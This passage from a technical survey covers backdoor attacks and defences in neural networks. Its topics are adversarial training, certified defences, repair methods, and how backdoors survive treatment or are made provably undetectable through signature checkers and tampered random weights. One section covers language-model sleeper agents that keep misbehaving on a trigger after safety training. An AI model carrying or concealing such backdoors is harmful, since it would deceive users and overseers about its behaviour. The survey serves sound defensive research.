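In reported experiments, two filters for poisoned training data, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did worse with adversarial training, while trigger inversion recovered complicated triggers more easily. These comparisons are hard to interpret because ordinary training used relabelled pictures and adversarial training used correctly labelled ones, so either the labels or the training method could be responsible for the differences.

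### Triggers that adversarial training does stop

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the budget and the trigger. With a 3-by-3 checkerboard trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they saw the same effect as Weng and colleagues. The backdoor grew stronger as the budget increased, and it worked every time at 12/255. At 16/255 it almost disappeared, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70 per cent.

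Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a faint Hello Kitty overlay from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent and left clean accuracy at 87.17 per cent. An overlay at 10 per cent strength changes each pixel value by at most 25 brightness steps, and by 8 or 9 on average if the two pictures' values are unrelated and evenly spread. A small perturbation can cancel much of that change. Random noise that reduced accuracy about as much left the success rate at 56.86 per cent, so the defence depends on finding a damaging perturbation, not just on disturbing the picture.

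Gao and colleagues tried to stop the checkerboard without such a large budget by using an inner attack that moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, for instance by slightly rotating or stretching the picture. This cut the success rate to 3.03 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 84.21 per cent. They suggest that the movement breaks up the patch. Moving pixels did not stop the overlay. In the 2023 journal version, they report that the method needed a larger budget when the attacker also changed the labels, and that it failed when the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training set.

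A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues also combined the two forms of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent. Clean accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from about 76 to about 57 per cent, and an attack that overlaid random noise still succeeded 22.88 per cent of the time.

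*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) provides the clearest comparison because it tests the same adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255, against seven attacks on three image datasets. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after this training.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
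| TrojanNN patch | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Patch with correct labels | 100 | 69.6 | 97.7 |
| Stripes that vary by picture | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Blended overlay | 3.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| SSBA (faint, varies by picture) | 7.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| WaNet (warp) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The studies largely agree once the triggers are grouped by how strongly they change the pixels. Adversarial training removes most backdoors whose triggers the inner attack can disrupt, and it preserves or strengthens those whose triggers it can't. Whether the trigger stays the same from picture to picture matters less, as the results with stripes show. Weng and colleagues found a large increase in backdoor success partly because their backdoor attack was weak after ordinary training. A relabelled sticker already works almost every time after ordinary training, so its success rate can't rise much.

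A trigger can survive adversarial training even if it fits inside the perturbation budget. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), a trigger built as an adversarial perturbation did so on three kinds of network.

A theoretical result points to the same trade-off between backdoor protection and accuracy. For a small budget ε on the perturbation's total length, the worst loss is approximately

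L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖

so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the gradient at the pixels. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a penalty on the square of this gradient. He proved, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that it weakens backdoors but also reduces how well the model can fit its data. In his CIFAR experiments with a small L-shaped trigger, a stronger penalty lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. This matches what Gao and colleagues saw at 16/255, though Granziol tested the penalty and not adversarial training itself.

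Adversarial training may also reveal a problem with the training data. In an experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), it kept the backdoor attack's success rate at or below 5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under ordinary training. As the share of poisoned pictures grew, the network's error on perturbed training pictures rose from 9 to 41 per cent, presumably because the network could not learn labels that depended on the trigger. A defender could treat such a rise as a warning, but only for triggers that adversarial training suppresses.

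### Filtering first, then training

Zhao and Wressnegger base a defence on the difference between visible and faint triggers. They first train an ordinary network on all the data and attack every training picture with perturbations of at most 2/255. They then discard the pictures whose labels the attack hardly affects, which include nearly all those with a visible trigger. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this cut the poisoned share of the data from 10 per cent to 0.13 per cent. Finally, they train a new network adversarially on the remaining pictures to defend against the faint triggers. The seven attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 3.0 per cent, and the highest was 6.9 per cent. Clean accuracy averaged 82.9 per cent, close to that of adversarial training alone.

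The filter relies on the assumption that visible triggers resist perturbations and faint ones don't. But in a similar experiment by Yin and colleagues, pictures with a faint WaNet trigger took more PGD steps to change than those with a visible BadNets patch. The number of steps depends on the size of each step, which may explain some of the disagreement. The disagreement matters less for this defence than for one that has to find every poisoned picture, because the second stage can suppress WaNet even if the filter misses it.

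Defenders can also fine-tune a finished model on adversarial examples to make it unlearn a backdoor, as Mu and colleagues did.

### A similar result in language models

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. They then searched for prompts that provoked the misbehaviour without the trigger, and trained the models to behave well on those. The models improved on such prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger, which they apparently recognised more precisely than before.

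As with Weng and colleagues' stickers, adversarial training didn't teach the language models to ignore the trigger. The search didn't find the trigger in the language models, while in the image models it was present in the poisoned pictures but too strong for the inner attack to remove. The language models also had their backdoors before adversarial training began, whereas the image models learned theirs during it.

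### A backdoor-like failure without an attacker

Fast adversarial training saves computation by replacing PGD with a single gradient step. It sometimes fails suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes very good at resisting the single-step attack but loses its resistance to PGD.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report a CIFAR-10 network that, at the end of training, labelled 76.62 per cent of pictures correctly under the single-step attack but none under ten-step PGD. Earlier in training, it had reached 26.01 per cent under PGD. Someone who checked only the single-step result would have thought the defence was still improving.

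They argue that the network has learned to identify the class from the perturbation. The attack computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that uses this information does well in training without learning to resist other attacks. Zhao and colleagues compare the perturbation to a trigger that activates a separate pathway, although this trigger indicates the correct class and nobody planted it.

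To test the idea, they averaged the perturbation directions within each class and added a loss term that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average. The failure did not occur, and the network's final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99 per cent. This supports the claim that a pattern shared within each class causes the failure, although the extra term may also have helped simply by making the perturbations more varied.

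Two remedies borrowed from backdoor research had mixed success. Fine-tuning on clean pictures restored some resistance, but the failure tended to return when fast training continued. Penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable. The comparison between the two problems has therefore been useful, although their similar behaviour is only indirect evidence that they share a mechanism.

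### Guarantees for a single picture

Experiments test a defence only against the attacks researchers have tried, and an attacker can combine methods. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) showed that a trigger and a perturbation that work only together can get past defences designed for either one. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the predicted label.

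Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take under any permitted perturbation. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no permitted perturbation can change the label. Weng and colleagues trained networks this way and certified 84.1 per cent of MNIST digits, but the backdoor attack succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.3 per cent after ordinary training. This did not violate the guarantee, because the sticker that triggered the backdoor was not a permitted perturbation.

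Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the picture can change before that label might. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class has probability p, with p above one half. The label then stays the same for every perturbation δ with

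‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the perturbation's total length, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. Turning one black pixel white is a perturbation of length √3, or about 1.73, so this certificate doesn't cover even a single-pixel trigger of that strength. If an attacker changes all 150,528 inputs of a photograph equally, the certificate covers a change of less than one brightness step per input. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same within the limit, so the label may still be wrong.

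Such a certificate remains valid if the model has a backdoor, because the proof depends only on how the finished model responds. If someone made a certified picture by adding a trigger within the certificate's limit, the original picture must receive the same label, so the trigger can't have caused that label. A larger trigger can cause the label, and the certificate may then show that the attacker's label is stable.

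### Guarantees against patches and poisoned data

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a different certificate, which covers visible patches. The method classifies a picture many times, showing the network only a narrow band of it each time, and then takes a vote. Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide, each band is 4 wide, and one band starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches only 8 of the 32 bands. At worst, it moves 8 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so if the lead is more than 16 votes, the patch cannot change the label.

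This guarantee covers every pattern and position, for one patch up to the stated size. It therefore protects against both attacks, whether the attacker optimised the patch after training or planted it as a trigger. It doesn't cover larger patches or triggers that spread across the picture, such as overlays and warps. A network that receives only a narrow band of the picture also has less information, which lowers clean accuracy.

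Certificates against poisoning instead guarantee a model's prediction against a limited number of changes to the training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, also from 2020, Levine and Feizi split the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part according to its content, so an inserted picture affects only one model. If 150 of 250 models vote for one class and 60 for the next, up to 44 inserted pictures cannot change the result. Altering an existing picture can affect two models, because it amounts to removing one picture and inserting another.

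On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test pictures against nine inserted pictures. The attack by Feng and colleagues needed only five poisoned pictures, but if the attacker altered existing pictures, each would count as two changes, for a total of ten, just over that limit. The certificate is conservative, so the attack might still fail.

The guarantee is that the vote on a particular test picture, even one with a trigger, is the same as it would have been without the poisoned data. This rules out a planted backdoor as long as the amount of poisoned data is within the limit, but an adversarial patch or a natural trigger could still fool models trained without poisoned data. A defender who wants protection from both attacks also needs a certificate that covers changes to the input.

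*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the training set. The defender trains many models on noisy copies of the data and takes a vote among their predictions. The guarantee holds up to a limit on the combined size of the changes to the training pictures, rather than on the number of pictures changed, so it works better against faint triggers in a few pictures than against bright stickers in many.

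### Planting a backdoor as a trap

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Willson and colleagues, 2020) uses backdoors to defend against adversarial examples. The defender plants a secret trigger, called a trapdoor, for each class that needs protection. An attacker who later runs PGD towards that class should find the trapdoor, because it is an easy way to raise the class's score. The resulting adversarial example produces activations similar to those of the trigger.

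To detect this, the defender records the average activations of pictures that contain the trapdoor, then flags any new picture whose activations are too similar. The method detected standard attacks well and barely affected clean accuracy. But it depends on the attack taking the shortcut, and the conflicting results of Mu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples don't reliably follow planted backdoors. A defender can at least choose a trapdoor that standard attacks tend to find.

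An attacker who knows about the trap can look for ways to avoid it. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the basic version to zero without using larger perturbations. Shan and colleagues then strengthened the defence. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, introduced an attack that evaded four detectors, including one based on trapdoors.

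## Can a backdoor be removed, and what remains afterwards?

An attacker adds a backdoor to a model, so a defender can try to remove it and keep the rest. In principle, the goal is to recover the model that training would have produced without the attack. Defenses against adversarial examples have no such goal, because even a model that nobody has tampered with is vulnerable to them. This vulnerability comes from the same training that makes the model accurate, so a defender can reduce it only by changing what the model learns, as adversarial training does. The same is true of natural triggers.

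The surest way to remove a backdoor is to train a new model on trusted data, but a defender with enough trusted data to do that would hardly need the suspect model. Most repair methods therefore assume that the defender has only a small clean set, often 5 per cent of the size of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on clean pictures in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. However, none of these pictures contains the trigger, so the training does not penalise that response. If the model already labels the pictures correctly, the loss is small and the weights hardly change.

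*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports this in two CIFAR-10 models with a clean-label backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the model with a 5 per cent poisoning rate already labelled 99 per cent of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed its activations. The model with a 10 per cent rate started at 92 per cent, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more and made the backdoor much weaker. Poisoning more pictures may therefore make a backdoor easier to remove.

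Pruning removes parts of the network instead. *Fine-Pruning* removes the units that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest. Small changes to the neurons can activate a backdoor, so adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to such changes.

Wu and colleagues found that how much the defender prunes strongly affects both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Researchers can measure both because they planted the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

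Distillation repairs the suspect model using a second network, called the teacher. The teacher may be a copy of the suspect model in which fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation trains the suspect model to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture each layer responds most strongly. Giving this matching too much weight in training reduces clean accuracy, while too little allows a blended trigger to survive.

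Selective Amnesia, a more drastic method from the TrojAI programme, first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both its original task and the attacker's. It then retrains the model on the original task using a small, correctly labelled set.

Unlearning trains the model to ignore the trigger. The defender adds the trigger to clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them. This requires the trigger itself or a good reconstruction of it, such as one from Neural Cleanse.

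### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for the trigger

Progressive Backdoor Erasing, a method from Mu and colleagues, replaces the unknown trigger with adversarial examples. It relies on their finding that adversarial examples for a backdoored model tend to resemble triggered images. With a small clean set, the method has three steps:

1. Compute an untargeted adversarial example for each picture, using the suspect model.
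2. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the unperturbed pictures to restore clean accuracy.

Starting from the suspect model's weights θ₀, step 2 minimises

Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where each δᵢ is the change that most raises L(θ₀, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) within the perturbation budget.

This resembles adversarial training, but it uses clean pictures. Adversarial training has strengthened sticker backdoors in experiments where the training set still contained stickers with the attacker's label, because relying on the stickers helped the model predict those labels.

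A defender without a clean set can start from a random sample of the suspect training data and repeat the procedure. After each round, the defender compares the outputs of the original and repaired models on every training picture and keeps the pictures on which they agree most, because the models should agree on clean pictures and disagree on triggered ones. In a test with a blended trigger, the average precision of ranking the pictures by agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over several rounds.

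With clean pictures, the method cut the success rate of all five attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99 or 100 per cent to below 1.5 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Without them, it did nearly as well against four of the attacks, but BadNets still succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time. Mu and colleagues attribute this to poisoned pictures that remained in the sample, since a visible patch needs only a few to work.

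The adversarial examples clearly help. After ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, the BadNets trigger still worked 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent after the new method. But the examples may not have imitated the trigger, since perturbations mostly missed the BadNets patch in the vision transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues. The repair may work partly because difficult examples change the weights more than easy ones do. Mu and colleagues also chose different perturbation settings for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

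Once the backdoor has faded, the model's adversarial examples are ordinary ones, so the procedure becomes adversarial training. Niu and colleagues use this in an extended version meant to protect a model against both backdoor and adversarial attacks.

### Unlearning the errors that two models share

In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that not all adversarial examples help to remove a backdoor. If the repaired model still assigns a triggered picture to the target class, it makes the same mistake as the original backdoored model. The defender therefore needs to remove only shared adversarial examples, which both models assign to the same wrong class.

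To find them, the method runs PGD on both models at once. It looks for a change that raises the loss of both and keeps their outputs similar. If the original model gives the perturbed picture a wrong label ỹ, the method trains the repaired model to avoid that label. With the weightings that Wei and colleagues used, it minimises

Σᵢ [ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) − log(1 − p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

where p is the probability that the repaired model gives to ỹ. The second term applies only when ỹ is wrong. It is about 4.6 if the repaired model gives ỹ a probability of 0.99, and about 0.01 if it gives ỹ a probability of 0.01. The first term preserves accuracy on clean pictures.

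Wei and colleagues prove that the backdoor's success rate cannot exceed the proportion of pictures with such a shared error, provided the trigger fits within the perturbation budget. The training can only approximate this limit, because five steps of PGD may miss some shared errors. Wei and colleagues allowed each input to change by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, more than six times the usual 8.

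On TinyImageNet, the method reduced the success rates of BadNets, a blended overlay and two other attacks to below 1 per cent, but it failed against WaNet. The researchers attribute the failure to the perturbation budget, because the warp changed some pixels by 0.348 on average on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where the method worked. The budget can't be the whole explanation, because the white square used by BadNets also changes most of the pixels it covers by more than 0.2, yet the method removed BadNets on both datasets.

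### How the methods compare

Mu et al. and Wei et al. tested several of the same repairs on CIFAR-10. Both used the same type of convolutional network, a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and a clean set of 5 per cent. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after repair, with Mu et al.'s result before the slash and Wei et al.'s after it. The SIG attack adds faint stripes to correctly labelled pictures, and the input-aware attack uses a different pattern for each picture.

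| Repair | BadNets | Blended | SIG | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 70.7 / 57.1 | 65.9 / 99.3 | 85.7 / 26.2 | 99.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.7 / 4.9 | 1.8 / 84.9 | 1.3 / 36.4 | 1.4 / 1.3 |
| Neural Cleanse, then unlearning | 0.8 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 99.9 | 1.8 / 98.3 | 99.2 / 0.8 |
| Attention distillation | 2.2 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 97.7 | 4.6 / 10.7 | 4.6 / 1.7 |
| Progressive Backdoor Erasing | 1.1 / – | 0.9 / – | 1.4 / – | 1.1 / – |
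| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | – / 1.5 | – / 6.1 | – / 1.7 | – / 1.3 |

The two teams report fairly similar results for BadNets, except with fine-pruning, but very different results for the blended overlay. Where Neural Cleanse failed, the attack success rate and clean accuracy were exactly the same as before treatment, apparently because it detected no backdoor and left the model unchanged. Differences in trigger strength and tuning probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Each team's method did well in its own tests, but these figures alone are not enough to rank the methods.

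Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to try to settle such disagreements. They ran 11,492 evaluations, each pairing an attack with a defence, across four datasets, four types of network and poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of clean accuracy. BadNets was easy to remove, but the blended overlay, which dates from 2017, resisted most methods on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on TinyImageNet than on the other three datasets. A defence that works against BadNets on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail against harder attacks or on harder datasets.

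The comparison also measured how many triggered pictures went back to their true class. Recovery was best on CIFAR-10, followed by traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so it fell as the number of classes rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the true class is harder to recover when there are more alternatives. Ordinary errors explain part of the pattern, since an ordinary model classifies only about 58 per cent of clean TinyImageNet pictures correctly. They don't explain all of it, because recovery was worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, even though models are more accurate on traffic signs.

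### Transformers and the TrojAI test

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, and some repairs don't carry over easily to vision transformers. Adversarial neuron pruning, for example, uses information from batch normalisation layers, which standard vision transformers lack. A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego found that many methods that work on convolutional networks perform poorly on transformers.

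The same team reports that two of its repairs work on both. One replaces the final layer with a fixed set of evenly spaced directions, one for each class, and fine-tunes the rest of the network. The other, MergeGuard, simplifies neighbouring layers until it can merge them, which removes units that the backdoor uses. Weight orthogonalisation also removed most backdoors from vision transformers, but the defender must have the trigger to use it.

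TrojAI tested repairs on traffic-sign classifiers in June 2024, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Its score, called fidelity, combines the reduction in attack success with the clean accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

Here A is the attack success rate and C is the clean accuracy, with 0 marking values before treatment and 1 marking values after. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

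Simple weight pruning scored 0.52. Doing nothing would have scored 0.5 if half the models had a backdoor, as was usual in the programme. After pruning, attacks still succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71 per cent for backdoored models and only 51 per cent for models without a backdoor. SRI's network, which corrects activations while the model is running, scored 0.94 but leaves the backdoor in the weights.

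The damage that repairs do to clean models matters because a buyer often doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. Published comparisons usually start from models with a known backdoor, so they don't measure this damage.

### Can the backdoor come back?

A treated model may ignore the trigger but retain most of what it learned about it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by briefly retraining treated models on a small set that included a few triggered pictures with the attacker's label. A clean model learned almost nothing about the trigger from so little training. If a treated model quickly learns to respond to the trigger, some of the backdoor has probably survived.

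All five repair methods failed this test. After retraining, the average attack success rate rose by about 82 percentage points for adversarial neuron pruning and 85 for a fine-tuning method called FST, although both had seemed among the most effective. The result held across several datasets, networks and poisoning rates.

One treatment, fine-tuning models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels, did last. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.3 per cent after treatment and 2.2 per cent after retraining. This shows that a lasting repair is possible, but only for someone who knows the trigger. The result doesn't quite show that the backdoor had disappeared from the weights, because the models had also been trained to ignore that trigger, which might have made it harder for them to relearn it.

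To see how far each repair had moved a model, Min and colleagues mixed its weights with those of the original backdoored model:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁

A repair can be tested by mixing the repaired model with the backdoored one in different proportions and measuring how often the trigger works. With the usual repairs, the trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, it worked at most 2 per cent of the time until the backdoored model made up more than 80 per cent. The usual repairs seem to change the model only until the trigger fails, which leaves it close to a model in which the trigger works.

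Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the model further. It uses a reconstructed trigger and calculates each training step at weights slightly closer to the backdoored model:

min_θ Σ L(θ + ρ·d/‖d‖, x, y), with d = θ₀ − θ

The backdoor is still partly active at those weights, so training continues to correct it. On CIFAR-10, treatment lowered clean accuracy from 94.6 to 92.7 per cent and left an average attack success rate of 2.2 per cent, which rose to 4.6 per cent after retraining. On TinyImageNet, retraining raised the average success rate from 1.6 to 7.5 per cent, and the faint SSBA trigger's rate to 14.3 per cent. The main CIFAR-10 results also used different values of ρ for different attacks, though a defender could choose ρ by setting a minimum clean accuracy.

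Retraining requires access to the weights, so Min and colleagues also tested whether a faint change to triggered pictures could reactivate the backdoor in a repaired model without altering the model itself. The change raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on pictures without the trigger. Changes prepared for models repaired with one method had an average success rate of 32 per cent on models repaired with another.

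The researchers conclude that these changes are not ordinary adversarial perturbations, because the changes didn't work on clean models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an earlier version did work on clean models and the researchers then added a penalty to prevent this. The retraining test is more convincing, since clean models passed it without that kind of adjustment.

### Do other patterns activate the same backdoor?

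*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, argues that even a defender who knows the trigger may target it rather than the backdoor itself. The paper starts from the idea that a network maps many different pictures to similar internal features. The original trigger moves those features in a direction that raises the target class's score. Any other change to the picture that moves them the same way should have a similar effect, so the backdoor should also respond to patterns the attacker never used.

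The argument assumes that the trigger still works after most small disturbances, and that it moves most pictures in roughly the same direction inside the network. Both assumptions are plausible for an effective backdoor. The paper calls the result a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable, but the argument only explains why they are likely, since their existence does not strictly follow from the assumptions.

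The researchers looked for such patterns using a targeted search similar to PGD that also rewarded moving the features in the trigger's direction. They ran it on CIFAR-10 models treated with attention distillation or with BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons. The table shows how often (%) the original trigger and the new patterns produced the target class after treatment. In a clean model, the original trigger produces the target class about 10 per cent of the time.

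| Attack | BAN: original | BAN: new patterns | Distillation: original | Distillation: new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

These figures would be strong evidence of a surviving backdoor if the same search failed on clean models, but the paper reports no such comparison. The search computes a new pattern for each picture, so each result is a standard adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues could use such patterns to make a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor give labels of their choice. The match with the trigger's direction isn't conclusive either, because the researchers measured it just before the final layer, where anything that looks like the target class would move the features in a similar direction.

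The paper also tested unlearning with the real trigger and correct labels, which lasted best in Min and colleagues' experiments. It stopped the original trigger except in the input-aware attack, but the search still found effective patterns. The two papers' results are compatible because Min and colleagues tested whether the original trigger could return after retraining, while the later paper tested whether any small change could produce the target class. An ordinary clean model could pass the first test and fail the second.

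Training on the new patterns with correct labels didn't help much. A new search on CIFAR-10 afterwards still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for BadNets, WaNet and the blended overlay. The researchers take this as a sign that the backdoor covers a large region inside the network. But a model with no backdoor might well behave the same way, since adversarial training has to produce new examples continually as the weights change.

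A better test would look for one fixed pattern that works on many pictures and compare how well it works on treated and clean models. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* leaves fixed patterns to future work.

### Reading a low attack success rate

A low attack success rate after treatment shows that a known trigger no longer reliably produces the attacker's label, but the trigger may still cause errors. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, fine-pruning cut WaNet's success rate on TinyImageNet from 99.5 to 3.9 per cent, and clean accuracy was still 53.8 per cent. Yet the model correctly classified only 2.4 per cent of the pictures warped by the trigger. The trigger still made it fail almost every time, usually with a different wrong label, which may be no improvement for a car approaching a stop sign.

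This repair still scores 96.3 out of 100 on the defence effectiveness rating, a common measure that combines the drop in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy. The rating does not measure whether triggered pictures return to their true class, so Wu and colleagues added a score that does. Shared Adversarial Unlearning can fail in a similar way, because a repaired model can meet the method's objective by making a different mistake from the original model. Against the blended overlay on TinyImageNet, the method reduced the attack success rate to 0.06 per cent, but the repaired model correctly labelled only 25.3 per cent of triggered pictures, about half its clean accuracy.

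A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these figures on their own model, and has to rely on how the repair performed against other backdoors. The results for the blended overlay show how much that performance can vary. If someone later fine-tunes the repaired model on untrusted pictures, even a few that contain the trigger might restore the backdoor. TrojAI's organisers leave the user to decide how much remaining attack success and lost accuracy to accept.

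## Can a backdoor be hidden so that no test finds it?

A backdoor that evades every published test may still be found by a new one. To rule that out, an attacker would need a proof that no test can find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs, using methods from cryptography.

Cryptographers usually argue that a code is secure by proving that breaking it would require solving a problem nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make the same kind of argument about detecting backdoors. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability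 covers tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that use all of its weights.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message by computing a string of bits from the message and the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't sign a new message without the secret key. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that these functions exist.

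The attacker takes a finished two-class classifier h and adds a signature checker. The checker reads each input as a main part w, a single bit y and a block of bits σ:

h̃(w, y, σ) = the class that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The attacker activates the backdoor by choosing y, signing (w, y) and writing the signature into σ. For example, a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 150,528 values in a photograph, changing each by at most one brightness step.

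An ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and a tester without the secret key can't make one, so the tester can't find a difference between h̃ and h by querying them. The construction works for any classifier, however it was trained. Anyone who sees a yellow sticker used as a trigger can copy it, but seeing pictures with valid signatures doesn't help an onlooker make new ones.

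Someone who looks inside the model may well notice the checker, so this backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Even after noticing it, they can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged, though a buyer might become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

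### Hiding a key in random weights

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. In one of them the hidden units compute cosines, and the label is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) )

An honest trainer draws each list of weights gᵢ from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ · k lies close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which changes the sign of every term and so flips the label.

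Distinguishing these weights from weights without a backdoor is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards also rely on the difficulty of such problems. A second theorem covers hidden units that output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative. In this case, the secret is a direction with few non-zero entries, along which the weights vary slightly more than they would without the backdoor. Finding such a direction is called the sparse PCA problem.

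In both cases the attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. But the cosine trigger is in effect a universal perturbation that the attacker planted. It is the same vector for every input, so anyone who sees one picture with and without it can subtract the two to recover the trigger and use it on other pictures.

### Robustness that no test can confirm

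These results also apply to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples within a given perturbation size, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker could then deliver a classifier that had an adversarial example for every input but passed every efficient test of robustness. A test that found even one of those examples would distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, which the theorem rules out.

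If no test can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one, a sound method for proving robustness can't certify either, because it must reject the backdoored one and certifying only the honest one would distinguish them. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new, smoothed classifier rather than the one the supplier delivered. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose a version of it as a partial remedy. It works only if the added noise is larger than the change the backdoor needs, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

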